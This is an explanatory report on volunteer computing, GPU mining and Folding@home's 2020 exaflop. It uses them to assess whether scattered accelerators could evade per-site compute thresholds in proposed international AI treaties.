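# Volunteer computing and GPU cryptocurrency mining as evidence about pooling dispersed hardware

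## What it takes to pool scattered hardware

Pooling means putting hardware in many places, often with many owners, to work on one task. People have done this on a large scale several times. In 2020 volunteers gave the protein-simulation project Folding@home enough spare computer time to pass an exaflop, or 10^18 calculations per second. Between 2015 and 2022 the owners of millions of graphics cards (GPUs) earned money by using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. More recently a few start-ups have trained AI models on machines that other people contribute over the internet. Most of the computing power in these pools came from accelerators, which are chips built to do many calculations at once. Accelerators include the GPUs in gaming computers and the far more expensive chips in AI data centres.

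These episodes bear on several proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model, and would enforce the limit by tracking accelerators. Large data centres are easy to find, but thousands of chips may also sit in offices, laboratories and spare rooms, in groups too small for inspectors to bother with. Whether an agreement can ignore these chips depends on whether anyone could make them work together.

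### Counting by site and counting in total

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 data-centre accelerator. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. This is a per-site threshold, which limits the chips in one place, rather than an aggregate threshold, which limits the total across all places.

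Suppose a country lets any site keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without inspection, and its treaty partners will tolerate at most 10,000 unmonitored ones in the whole country. If two thousand firms own ten each, every firm is under the per-site limit, but together they hold 20,000, twice the national limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their rated speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the amount above which their draft bans training outright. On the same arithmetic, 20,000 would need about 14 hours if they worked together as well as chips in one building do, which is hard to achieve with scattered hardware.

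The draft tries to close the gap by treating a set of chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owners network them to run a job jointly. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because ordinary home connections are slower. A pool running over home connections would therefore count as a cluster only under the third test, the one an inspector cannot check by looking at a building or its cables.

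Lowering the per-site threshold to cover small lots would not help much, because small sites are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Cooling is a large part of the reason. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a chiller plant that looks odd on a building of its size, whereas 100 fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for rogue data centres. Two other proposals, included in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, avoid some of the difficulty by starting regulation higher,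 at the equivalent of roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, although most of the large pools of the past ran on them.

Opinions differ on how much the small lots matter. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) accepts that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing capacity, but argues that the untracked remainder, however small a fraction, can undermine an agreement if it is big enough for one large training run. The draft treaty makes the same point, but Barnett co-wrote it, so it is not an independent opinion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a related evasion, "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a modest job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens this to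 splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit, and calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile".

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think such fears are overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, they note that only around a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for a frontier training run, even one spread across several locations. Anyone else would have to spend millions or billions on new sites, and governments could monitor the purchases. This seems right for a single builder who has to buy the chips. The argument is weaker for chips that thousands of people already own for other reasons, and volunteer computing and mining are the best evidence available on that case.

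### What a chip can do and what a link can carry

Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it can do per second. The H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers, the format used for the two-year figure above. A chip's rating therefore depends on the number format, and published totals for different pools may use different formats. Mining involves no decimal arithmetic, so miners measure speed by hashrate, the number of guesses per second, which has no fixed conversion to FLOP/s.

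A chip's rated FLOP/s is also a maximum. Utilisation, the share of that maximum a job actually uses, is well below 100 per cent even in purpose-built data centres. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent for one of the largest AI sites. Scher and colleagues assumed 50 per cent, which they called realistic but optimistic. Chips lose much of the rest waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips.

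Memory per card is the amount of data an accelerator can access immediately. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and recent gaming cards commonly have 8 to 32. A card that cannot hold its share of a job cannot take part in it, however fast the card is. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At 16 bits each, they fill about 1,340 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s, and training needs several times that much memory for its intermediate results. For this reason, Scher and colleagues include a memory limit in their definition of a cluster, to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small lots of hardware.

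A network link's bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency is the delay before data sent from one end arrives at the other. People often report latency as a round trip. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pluralis Research, a start-up that trains models over the internet, reports that data-centre links carry hundreds of gigabits per second between servers, and more inside each server, with latencies of a few microseconds. For internet connections, it gives hundreds of megabits per second at best and round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

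Many homes do worse than that. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* (2026) reports desktop speeds of 92 megabits per second for downloads and 39 for uploads, with a latency of 35 milliseconds. Ookla's *UK Broadband Network Performance Report H1 2026* (2026) gives download speeds of 68 to 273 megabits per second for six British providers, but upload speeds of only 19 to 70. Upload speed is usually the limit, since each member of a pool has to send results as well as receive them. A 400-gigabit data-centre link is about ten thousand times as fast as a 39-megabit upload.

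More money buys more bandwidth, but latency is harder to reduce because light in a glass fibre travels at only about 200,000 kilometres per second. A message between machines 6,000 kilometres apart therefore takes at least 30 milliseconds each way, and every connection along the route adds delay.

For these reasons, adding up the rated FLOP/s of many machines does not show how fast they would run as one computer. The total measures how much hardware there is. How close the machines come to that total when working together depends on how often they must exchange data. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home's exaflop as a rough sign of how much hardware people might pool, but warn against applying the figure to AI, where the calculations are very different.

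### Three kinds of work

Some jobs split into independent tasks, which machines can compute without exchanging data while they run. Protein simulation can work this way. The organisers prepare many separate simulations, send each one out as a work unit, and collect the result when the volunteer's machine has finished. Mining splits even more cleanly, because each card tries its own numbers and a wrong guess on one doesn't affect the others. A slow home connection hardly matters, because a card may calculate for hours between short messages. If a machine disappears, the organisers lose one work unit and send it to somebody else. For independent tasks, twice as many cards do about twice as much work.

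Other jobs need occasional exchanges. In reinforcement learning, a stage of AI training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and an automatic scorer decides which ones to reinforce. Scattered machines can produce the attempts, each using its own copy of the model. Epoch AI notes that these copies are often two to five updates out of date, so the machines don't have to wait for the newest one. The share of time lost depends on the ratio of calculation to exchange. A machine that calculates for 40 minutes and then spends 10 minutes on exchange is calculating four-fifths of the time, which is tolerable. If it needed the same 10 minutes after every minute of calculation, the pool would be close to useless.

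Scattered hardware is nearly useless for ordinary AI training, because the machines must synchronise at every step. In data parallelism, the simplest form of such training, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of text. It calculates how each parameter should change to predict that text better. The machines then average their changes and all apply the same update before starting the next batch. In a data centre, one step can take less than a second.

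For a model with P parameters, at 32 bits per change, each machine has to send and receive roughly 2 × 32 × P bits per step, or 64 gigabits for one billion parameters. A 400-gigabit-per-second link moves that in about a sixth of a second. A home connection takes about 18 minutes at 60 megabits per second, the typical upload speed that Epoch AI assumes. If the card took one minute to do its calculations, it would then stand idle for 18 minutes, and utilisation would be at most about 5 per cent. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI calculates that each update would take eight days and that training would need some 235,000 updates, or about 5,000 years in total.

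Splitting the model itself across machines does not remove the problem. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, so the model no longer has to fit in one card's memory. But Avraham and colleagues put the data passed from each machine to the next at hundreds of megabits for every small portion of a batch. Sending that much over a home connection takes several seconds each time, while a data centre would finish the same calculations in far less.

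Synchronised training has two further weaknesses in a mixed pool. First, every machine has to wait for the slowest one. If 99 cards finish a step in one second and the hundredth takes five, the 99 are idle for four seconds out of every five. Second, it handles churn (machines joining and leaving during the run) badly. With standard software, one machine dropping out in the middle of an exchange halts the whole job, and the operators have to restart from the last saved copy. Even in a data centre, Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but Meta owned the cluster and could replace a broken chip with an identical one. In an open pool, where machines may leave every few minutes, a run that restarts each time makes little progress.

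The boundary between the three kinds of work can shift because researchers have found ways to cut the traffic of AI training by a factor of a hundred or more, with some loss of quality. A pool that could handle only independent tasks in 2019 might do more today. The older pools are still evidence of how much hardware people will bring together, and on what terms.

### Five questions to ask of a pool

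A count of pooled hardware should include only the machines that worked, which can be far fewer than people registered or bought.

How quickly a pool forms matters because inspectors also need time. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them under monitoring. They have a chance to notice a pool that takes years to build, but one that forms within weeks might finish its work before anyone notices it.

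The reward affects who joins and how long they stay, since volunteers give computer time to a cause and miners sell it. It also affects secrecy, because a group that wants to hide a training run can hardly advertise for thousands of strangers' machines, though a government or a company with many branches would not need to.

How much an episode of pooled computing tells us about AI depends on the kind of work the hardware did. If a million cards ran independent tasks, that shows their owners were willing to take part, but it is very little evidence about whether the cards could have trained a model together.

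The last question is how much of the rated capacity was useful. Low utilisation is only a limited safeguard. In the invented example, the 20,000 scattered H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 operations in 14 hours at 50 per cent utilisation. If slow links held them to 5 per cent, they would take about six days. Even at half a per cent they would take two months, if the model fitted into the machines' memory and the pool stayed intact. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would set the ban at 10^27 operations. The same chips would need more than a year and a half to reach that total at 50 per cent utilisation, and about 16 years at 5 per cent.

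## Volunteer computing up to 2019

In volunteer computing, people give a project their computers' spare processor time, usually without pay. The first projects appeared in the mid-1990s, when many homes had an internet-connected computer that sat idle for most of the day. The organisers could not control these machines or rely on their connections, so they looked for problems that could be split into independent tasks.

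### From prime numbers to proteins

George Woltman founded one of the earliest projects, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), in January 1996. Its members look for prime numbers of the form 2^P − 1. The work divides easily because each value of P can be tested independently. GIMPS dates its first discovery to that November. Members have now found 18 such primes, 17 of them on hobbyists' own computers, according to Scientific American's *Record-Breaking Prime Number, 41 Million Digits Long, Blows Mathematicians’ Mind*. Luke Durant, a former Nvidia engineer, found the other in October 2024. He spent $2 million on the search, according to Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*. One member of an open pool can contribute far more hardware than the others, which a count of members does not show.

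SETI@home made volunteer computing famous. Its organisers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it on 17 May 1999 to search radio telescope recordings, mostly from Arecibo in Puerto Rico, for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI@home* that about a year of worldwide press coverage brought the project to a peak of roughly one million active participants. The number fell gradually once the coverage stopped.

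Counts of its machines vary widely. *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007) lists just under 600,000 participants with more than 1.3 million computers in February 2007, while Korpela and colleagues report 350,000 active computers in 2006. The larger count probably includes every machine that had ever joined.

Between 2006 and 2020 the number of active computers fell to 140,000, but SETI@home's throughput rose from about 100 trillion to 600 trillion FLOP/s. The average machine became about 15 times as fast, thanks to better processors and, from about 2010, graphics cards. Korpela and colleagues estimate that SETI@home performed roughly 6 × 10^23 operations in total. This looks high, since it implies an average of about 900 trillion FLOP/s over 21 years, more than they report for either 2006 or 2020. Even so, it is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. By the treaty's method of counting operations,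 16 H100s would match that total in a little over 14 months, although with 8-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for this kind of signal analysis.

Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University launched Folding@home in October 2000 to simulate how proteins fold into their working shapes. Such a simulation is hard to divide among computers because each moment depends on the one before. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that one processor of that time could simulate about a nanosecond of motion per day, so a microsecond would have taken nearly three years.

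Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) explain in *Folding@home* how the group got round this. A small protein typically stays unfolded for a long time and then folds quickly, at a random moment. If it folds at a constant rate k, the chance that a simulation of length t catches the event is 1 − e^(−kt), which is roughly kt when t is short. M separate simulations should then catch about M × k × t events, as many as one simulation M times as long. Suppose a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average. A 10-nanosecond simulation has only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it, but about ten out of 10,000 such simulations will, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

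The method works less well for proteins that pass through intermediate stages, because a short simulation may end before the last stage. The group later built a map of a protein's states from finished simulations and used it to choose the starting points of the next batch. The machines still exchanged no data while they ran, but the organisers had to collect one batch before planning the next.

In roughly its first year, Folding@home had more than 40,000 active participants, who contributed 10,000 years of processor time. That equals about 10,000 processors running continuously over that period.

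The teams behind these early projects each wrote their own software for handing out work. In 2002 David Anderson's team at Berkeley began developing BOINC, a platform that any research group could use, and SETI@home moved to it in 2005. Anderson's paper *BOINC* (2019) reports that by the end of 2018 there were about 30 volunteer projects, most of them using the platform. About 700,000 participating devices, with a total of 560,000 GPUs, delivered an average of 93 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of an exaflop).

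### One work unit from start to finish

The Arecibo receiver recorded a band of radio frequencies 2.5 megahertz wide. A program at Berkeley divided the recording into 256 narrower bands and cut each into 107-second pieces. A point in the sky usually took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, and neighbouring pieces overlapped by about 20 seconds, so any signal from that point fell entirely within at least one piece. Each piece became one work unit of about a million 4-bit samples, or half a megabyte. The motion of a distant planet would make a signal's frequency drift, so the volunteer's computer searched each work unit at 123,000 different drift rates, which took a great deal of calculation for such a small download.

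On BOINC, the client (the program the volunteer installs) starts every exchange with the server, which lets it work behind a home firewall. It sends a description of the computer and requests enough work to fill its queue. The server sets a deadline for each unit of work and chooses units that fit the computer's memory and disk and that the computer will probably finish in time. Anderson recommends units that take about an hour. The same unit might take five minutes on one device and a week on another, so a project can prepare units of several sizes and send the larger ones to faster computers.

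The client downloads the data and the scientific program, and checks the program's digital signature so that someone who breaks into the server cannot use it to spread malware. It normally runs the unit at the lowest priority, which leaves the processor free whenever the owner needs it. Every few minutes it has the program save its state in a checkpoint file, from which the calculation can resume after the computer has been switched off. When the unit is finished, the client uploads the result and reports it to the server, often together with several others.

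Some machines never return a result. Suppose the server sends out a unit on 1 March with a two-week deadline, and the owner sells the computer on 3 March. On 15 March the server treats the unit as lost and sends a copy to another volunteer, who returns the result on 18 March. The project has waited 17 days for that result, but no other machine has sat idle because of the delay. A shorter deadline would have reduced the delay but excluded slower computers. Anderson suggests deadlines of a few weeks for work that isn't urgent.

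In 2018 BOINC did not directly support jobs that depend on one another, as the steps of AI training do, and had no way to finish a job as fast as possible. Epoch AI counted 235,000 updates for a model like DeepSeek-V3. If each update took an hour, the length of a typical work unit, the run would last almost 27 years even if every machine met its deadline.

The organisers also had to spend money and effort on servers, bandwidth and software. SETI@home began with three desktop computers as its servers, which volunteers quickly overwhelmed, and ended up with about 20 dedicated machines. Outgoing work units filled the laboratory's 100-megabit internet connection, so the team rented one ten times as fast. By 2018 SETI@home had 86 versions of its software to suit volunteers' different processors, graphics cards and operating systems. Volunteers wrote some of the fastest versions.

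### Catching wrong answers

A volunteer's computer may return a wrong answer because it has overheated or the program has a bug. A few volunteers also faked results to earn credit. Sometimes a project can check an answer directly, for instance by testing whether a physical simulation conserved energy. Otherwise BOINC sends each unit to two unrelated machines and accepts the result if their answers agree. If the answers differ, the server sends out a third copy and keeps sending more until enough answers match or it reaches a limit on attempts.

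Two machines that do the same calculation correctly may give slightly different answers, because processors round decimal numbers differently and the differences build up. SETI@home therefore accepted a pair of results if their frequencies agreed within 0.1 hertz and their signal strengths within 1 per cent. In many physical simulations, tiny differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these, BOINC can send every copy of a unit to the same type of machine, so that correct answers are identical. In prime searches, almost every number tested is not prime, so a cheat could answer "not prime" each time and nearly always be right. To prevent this, projects can require intermediate figures that only a machine that did the calculation would have.

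Sending every unit to two machines more than doubles the work. If machines get 2 per cent of units wrong, 1,000 units need 2,000 initial runs, plus a third run in the roughly 40 cases where at least one of the two answers is wrong. Slightly more than half of the 2,040 runs therefore go to checking.

BOINC reduces this overhead by keeping a record of each machine. Once a machine has returned enough correct results in a row, the server duplicates only an occasional unit to check it. Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 units go to such trusted machines, and the server duplicates one in fifty of them, or about 20. It also duplicates the 20 units that go to newcomers. The total is about 1,040 runs, so checking adds 4 per cent to the work instead of doubling it. Korpela and colleagues report about the same gain in practice, with the loss of computing power falling from half to a few per cent.

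The saving lets some errors through. If trusted machines still make one mistake in a thousand, about one of the 960 or so unchecked results will be wrong. SETI@home could tolerate this because its later analysis looked for signals that persisted over long periods. AI training can tolerate fewer such errors because every later step builds on the updates already accepted.

### Who joined and how long they stayed

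Surveys that Anderson cites found that most volunteers were middle-aged men working in information technology. Voelz and colleagues describe some Folding@home members as curious about the science or personally affected by one of the diseases under study, and others as gamers and computer enthusiasts who enjoyed the technical challenge and earning points.

BOINC measures work done in points called credit. One unit stands for a day's calculation by a processor that runs at a billion FLOP/s. Websites ranked volunteers and teams by credit, and people usually formed teams by country, institution or type of computer. Korpela and colleagues say that the rankings led some volunteers to run SETI@home on more machines, recruit friends and family, or even buy computers with several graphics cards for the purpose. They do not estimate how much of the computing power came from this competition. Volunteers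 were also reluctant to switch projects and start again from zero credit, so BOINC introduced a combined total across projects.

Volunteers paid for the hardware and electricity. A project that delivered one petaflop cost its organisers about $100,000 a year, and Anderson calculated that the same capacity from Amazon's cloud service would cost $42 million. He used the price of machines that each performed only 50 billion FLOP/s, so his calculation exaggerates the saving compared with renting accelerators.

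Studies estimate that donated desktop computers are usable about 60 per cent of the time and mobile devices about 40 per cent. Utilisation was far lower. A typical new computer in 2018 had a peak speed of about 3 trillion FLOP/s, including its graphics card. If all 700,000 participating devices had matched that, their combined peak would have been 2,100 petaflops, and the 93 petaflops they delivered would be between 4 and 5 per cent of it. Many were probably slower, which would make the true share higher, but the yield was still low for independent tasks.

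The pool was also tiny compared with the hardware people owned. Anderson estimated that the world's two billion desktop and laptop computers had a combined peak of 6,000 exaflops. Studies suggest that 5 to 10 per cent of people who hear about volunteer computing take part. If everyone heard about it, and participants' machines were available 60 per cent of the time, the pool would have a capacity of 180 to 360 exaflops. The actual pool reached about a two-thousandth of the lower figure. Low utilisation explains part of the gap, but most of it exists because so few people joined. The pool had 700,000 devices, which is less than 0.04 per cent of two billion.

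Folding@home reached many more people through Sony, whose PlayStation 3 games console had an unusually fast processor. Console owners could start running Folding@home in March 2007. The project had already released a program for graphics cards in October 2006. On 16 September 2007, Folding@home became the first distributed computing project to pass a petaflop. The consoles alone reached that mark a week later, according to Sony Computer Entertainment (2007), which counted more than 670,000 registered console users by November. Every console had the same processor and memory, so the organisers avoided most of the trouble that home computers caused for SETI@home. By 2009 the whole project was sustaining about 5 petaflops (Beberg and Pande, 2009).

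Few console owners can have contributed for long. Sony ended the scheme in November 2012, and PlayStation Blog's *PS3 System Software Update (v4.30)* (2012) reported more than 15 million participants and over 100 million hours of computing. That averages about seven hours each in five and a half years, and the total is equivalent to some 2,000 consoles running continuously. A company that supplies both the device and its software can gather a large pool within months and close it with one update.

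By 2018 volunteer computing had shrunk from about a million people at the height of SETI@home to around 200,000. Anderson blames the lack of press coverage after 2001 and the way the projects were organised. Each project had its own name and website, which confused the public. Volunteers tended to stay with the projects they knew, so a research group that set up a new one risked getting no computing power. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own versions of the BOINC client, but this had no significant lasting effect on the number of volunteers. Folding@home had about 30,000 active users at the start of 2020, before the pandemic raised the figure to more than a million.

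### BOINC in 2026

BOINC's developers still maintain the software and released new client versions in April and May 2026. SETI@home, once BOINC's largest project, stopped sending out work in March 2020. World Community Grid, which hosts medical and environmental research, lists four projects as active, including one on cancer markers and one on rainfall in Africa.

The remaining projects for which figures exist are small. GPUGRID's *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026) shows about 1,750 active computers. BOINC Central, which Anderson developed for scientists who do not want to run their own server, had 603 active users in February 2026. They supplied 5.7 trillion FLOP/s, according to BOINC Projects' *BOINC Central*. That is less than 1 per cent of the rated 16-bit speed of one H100.

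LHC@home, which serves the particle physics laboratory CERN, is larger, but few of its users stay. In October 2025, LHC@home's *Server status* (2025) listed 178,872 users who had ever earned credit, but only 1,486 who had earned any recently. It also listed 27,064 recently active computers, about 18 for each active user, so some users probably contribute whole clusters from universities or companies.

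GIMPS, which uses its own software, has run for 30 years. On 4 September 2026 GIMPS (2026) reported a throughput of 21 petaflops and a total of 3.2 million processors and graphics cards. Most of these have probably left the project, because if all of them were working, each would average only 6.5 billion FLOP/s, well below the 16.5 billion that Anderson gave for the processors alone in an average volunteer's machine in 2018.

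## Folding@home in 2020

At the start of 2020, Greg Bowman, a former student of Folding@home's founder Vijay Pande, led the project from Washington University in St. Louis. Its researchers were studying inherited diseases, Ebola and other viruses. By late March, the project's total computing speed was, by one measure, ten times that of the world's fastest supercomputer.

### From the first appeal to an exaflop

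On 27 February Folding@home (2020) asked the public to donate computer time for research on the new coronavirus. Volunteers who run test versions of the software tried the first simulations, and on 10 March Folding@home (2020) released six sets of them to everyone. All six ran on graphics cards. Two simulated the part of the virus's spike protein that attaches to human cells, two an enzyme the virus needs in order to multiply, and two an antibody bound to a spike.

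In WashU's *Crowdsourced supercomputing project sets sights on coronavirus*, published on 19 March, Bowman said that some 400,000 volunteers had joined since late February. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports over 400,000 new devices within two weeks. On 25 March the project announced on Twitter that it had passed an exaflop. Its published total reached about 2.4 exaflops on 12 April. In *Virus War Goes Viral*, Merritt added this figure to an earlier report on the announcement.

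Folding@home reached an exaflop 27 days after the first appeal, so a pool can grow to this size well within the 120 days that the draft treaty would give governments to find their larger clusters. But Folding@home already had tested software, a scientific method that suited scattered machines and almost twenty years of experience, all of which a new project would have had to develop first.

Estimates of how many people took part differ by a factor of four. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that active devices grew from about 30,000 to over a million in less than three months. *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* (Strait, 2020) gives over 4 million devices "to date" in June, and *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19*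 (Wondwossen) gives 4.5 million volunteers. The larger figures probably include everyone who had run the software even once.

### How the project counted

Folding@home could not measure its speed directly. A volunteer's machine contacts the servers only when it fetches a work unit and when it returns the result, which may be tens of minutes or a few days later. Volunteers are anonymous and can switch off their machines at any time. The project therefore estimated its total speed by counting devices and multiplying the count by an assumed speed per device.

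*Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the statistics for 25 March, which list 356,000 Nvidia graphics cards, 79,000 AMD cards, and 594,000 ordinary processors with 4.6 million cores (parts of a processor that can work independently). The project counted a device as active if it had returned a work unit in the last 50 days. On 25 March that period reached back to 4 February, more than three weeks before the first appeal. A device was therefore still in the total if its owner had answered the appeal, returned one work unit and deleted the software the next day. The same is true of the 2.4 exaflops figure for April, when the 50 days reached back to 22 February.

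In their paper, Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that had been active within a three-day window. At the peak, they counted about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. That is about 155,000 fewer cards than in the statistics for 25 March, although the project's published total kept rising for weeks afterwards. Even a three-day window is generous, because a card that ran for one evening counts as much as one that ran day and night.

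Zimmerman and colleagues assumed that every graphics card ran at 3.53 trillion FLOP/s and every processor core at 12.7 billion. At those speeds, the cards contributed 988 petaflops and the cores 61, for a total of about 1.05 exaflops. They give 1.01, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. Graphics cards supplied about 94 per cent of the total.

The assumed speeds were low. A GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, is rated at 10.56 trillion FLOP/s on the same scale, three times the assumed figure. If every card had matched it, the total would have been about 3 exaflops. Zimmerman and colleagues call their estimate conservative for this reason, but they also assumed that every device ran continuously. If the cards were twice as fast as assumed but ran for only 12 hours a day, they would have done as much work as the estimate implies.

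A FLOP/s figure also depends on how the project counts operations. Folding@home's *FLOPS*, a page of questions and answers, distinguishes "native" FLOP/s from "x86" FLOP/s, named after the type of processor in most PCs. A graphics card can calculate an exponential or a square root in very few steps, while a PC processor needs many additions and multiplications. The project therefore counts an exponential as one native FLOP but 20 x86 FLOP, and a square root as 15 x86 FLOP. Code that performs 95 additions and five exponentials comes to 100 native FLOP or 195 x86 FLOP.

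All the exaflop figures so far are in x86 FLOP/s. In native FLOP/s, the project's total on 25 March was 768 petaflops, so it had not yet reached an exaflop when it announced one. The 2.4 exaflops in April would be about 1.2 native. The peak falls to about 0.53 exaflops with the three-day window and the native speed of 1.672 trillion FLOP/s that Zimmerman and colleagues give for each card. Native FLOP/s are better for comparing the project with other accelerators, because manufacturers do not count an exponential as 20 operations when they rate their chips.

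Folding@home's pool grew by 63 per cent in native FLOP/s between 20 and 25 March, from 470 to 768 petaflops. Its *Project Timeline* gives 470 petaflops and then, on 25 March, about 1.5 exaflops. The first figure is native and the second is x86, so a reader who overlooks the difference can wrongly conclude that the pool tripled.

### The comparison with Summit

Shilov compares the 1.5 exaflops with the 148.6 petaflops that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, scored on the standard benchmark, which makes Folding@home ten times as fast. Zimmerman and colleagues compare their lower estimate with Summit's theoretical peak of 200 petaflops and get a factor of five.

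Summit's benchmark score was measured while the whole machine solved one very large set of equations, using 64-bit numbers and exchanging data between its processors throughout. Folding@home's figure is an estimate for hundreds of thousands of separate jobs. It is also based on lower precision, since the GTX 980's rating is for 32-bit numbers, and the card is only about a thirtieth as fast with 64-bit numbers. Merritt notes that Summit had reached 3.3 exaflops on an AI task that mixed number formats. That is more than twice Folding@home's figure for 25 March.

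Not all scientists accept Folding@home's claim to have been the first exascale computer. *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* calls Frontier the first. Frontier is a later American supercomputer that delivers 1.19 exaflops from about 9,400 linked machines with four graphics processors each. These 37,600 processors, housed in 74 cabinets, can work together on one problem. Folding@home's 280,000 cards could not have done so at any useful speed, but protein simulation did not require it.

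### Joining short simulations together

A protein simulation moves every atom forward by a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), then starts the next step from the new positions. At 4 femtoseconds per step, a 40-nanosecond simulation takes ten million consecutive steps. Folding@home originally ran many short simulations separately, which worked less well for proteins that fold in several stages.

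Voelz and colleagues reproduce a 2001 calculation by Michael Shirts and Pande, who showed that if a protein has two barriers to cross, M separate simulations reach the final state less than M times as fast as one. The speed-up is the full factor of M if, each time one simulation crosses a barrier, all the others restart from the point it reached. But this requires the machines to communicate with each other, which volunteers' machines did not do.

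In 2004, Pande's group published another way around the problem, the Markov state model. The researchers collect snapshots from all the finished simulations and sort similar shapes into groups, called states. They then count how often a simulation in one state is in each of the others a fixed interval later, and turn these counts into probabilities. The method assumes that a protein's next move depends on its current state and not on how it got there. If so, they can combine simulations that ran on different machines, even if none covered the whole folding process.

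Suppose a protein has three states: closed, half-open and open. Of 1,000 intervals that begin in the closed state, 10 end half-open. Of 1,000 that begin half-open, 100 end closed and 20 end open. Of 1,000 that begin open, 100 end half-open. Perhaps no single simulation went all the way from closed to open. But in equilibrium, as many molecules must move in each direction between two neighbouring states, so:

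- 0.01 × closed = 0.10 × half-open, which makes the closed state ten times as common as the half-open one;
- 0.02 × half-open = 0.10 × open, which makes the half-open state five times as common as the open one.

The protein is therefore closed about 89 per cent of the time, half-open 9 per cent and open just under 2 per cent. Zimmerman and colleagues did the same calculation with 3,000 states for each spike protein and between 2,500 and 10,000 for the other proteins.

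A model like this is unreliable for states that the simulations have rarely visited, and a simulation that starts in the closed state will probably stay there. Adaptive sampling deals with this by choosing where each new simulation starts. Zimmerman and colleagues ran a batch of simulations, built a model from the results, ranked its states and started the next batch from the highest-ranked ones. Their ranking favoured states with a feature they were looking for, such as a wide opening in the spike, but also rewarded broad exploration so that the search did not keep returning to the same shapes. For the SARS-CoV-2 spike, they ran 22 rounds of 22 simulations, each 40 nanoseconds long, for a total of about 19 microseconds.

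The team ran these rounds for the spike on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, not on volunteers' machines, probably to avoid delay, since each round has to wait for the results of the last. If volunteers had taken three days to return every result, 22 rounds would have lasted more than two months. Once the search had found a wide range of shapes, the team sent these to Folding@home as starting points for independent simulations, which came to 1.1 milliseconds of simulated time for this spike. The coordinated search covered less than 2 per cent as much simulated time as the volunteers' work.

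Memory was not an obstacle either, because one gaming card could easily hold a complete job. The largest system, a spike and the water around it, had about 453,000 atoms, and their positions take up between 5 and 6 megabytes at 32 bits per coordinate.

### What the simulations found

The volunteers' machines produced a total of more than 0.1 seconds of simulated time across 36 sets of simulations, mostly of proteins from SARS-CoV-2 and its relatives. No single set accounts for more than about a tenth of that total. By comparison, a study in this field often covers a few microseconds of one protein.

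The spike was the best-known target. It consists of three interlocking proteins, each with a region that can bind to ACE2, a protein on the surface of human cells. These regions are usually tucked into the spike, where antibodies cannot easily reach them. Laboratory images had shown the spike closed and partly open. In the simulations it often opened much further, one region at a time, and exposed surfaces that had looked inaccessible. This explained how a known antibody, CR3022, could attach to a site that was buried in both of the states seen in the images.

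Zimmerman and colleagues also compared the spikes of three coronaviruses. The spike of the 2003 SARS virus was the most likely to be open enough to bind ACE2, followed by that of SARS-CoV-2. The spike of NL63, a much milder virus, never opened that far in the simulations. The team suggested that a virus whose spike stays closed evades the immune system better but infects cells less easily, though three viruses are too few to establish this.

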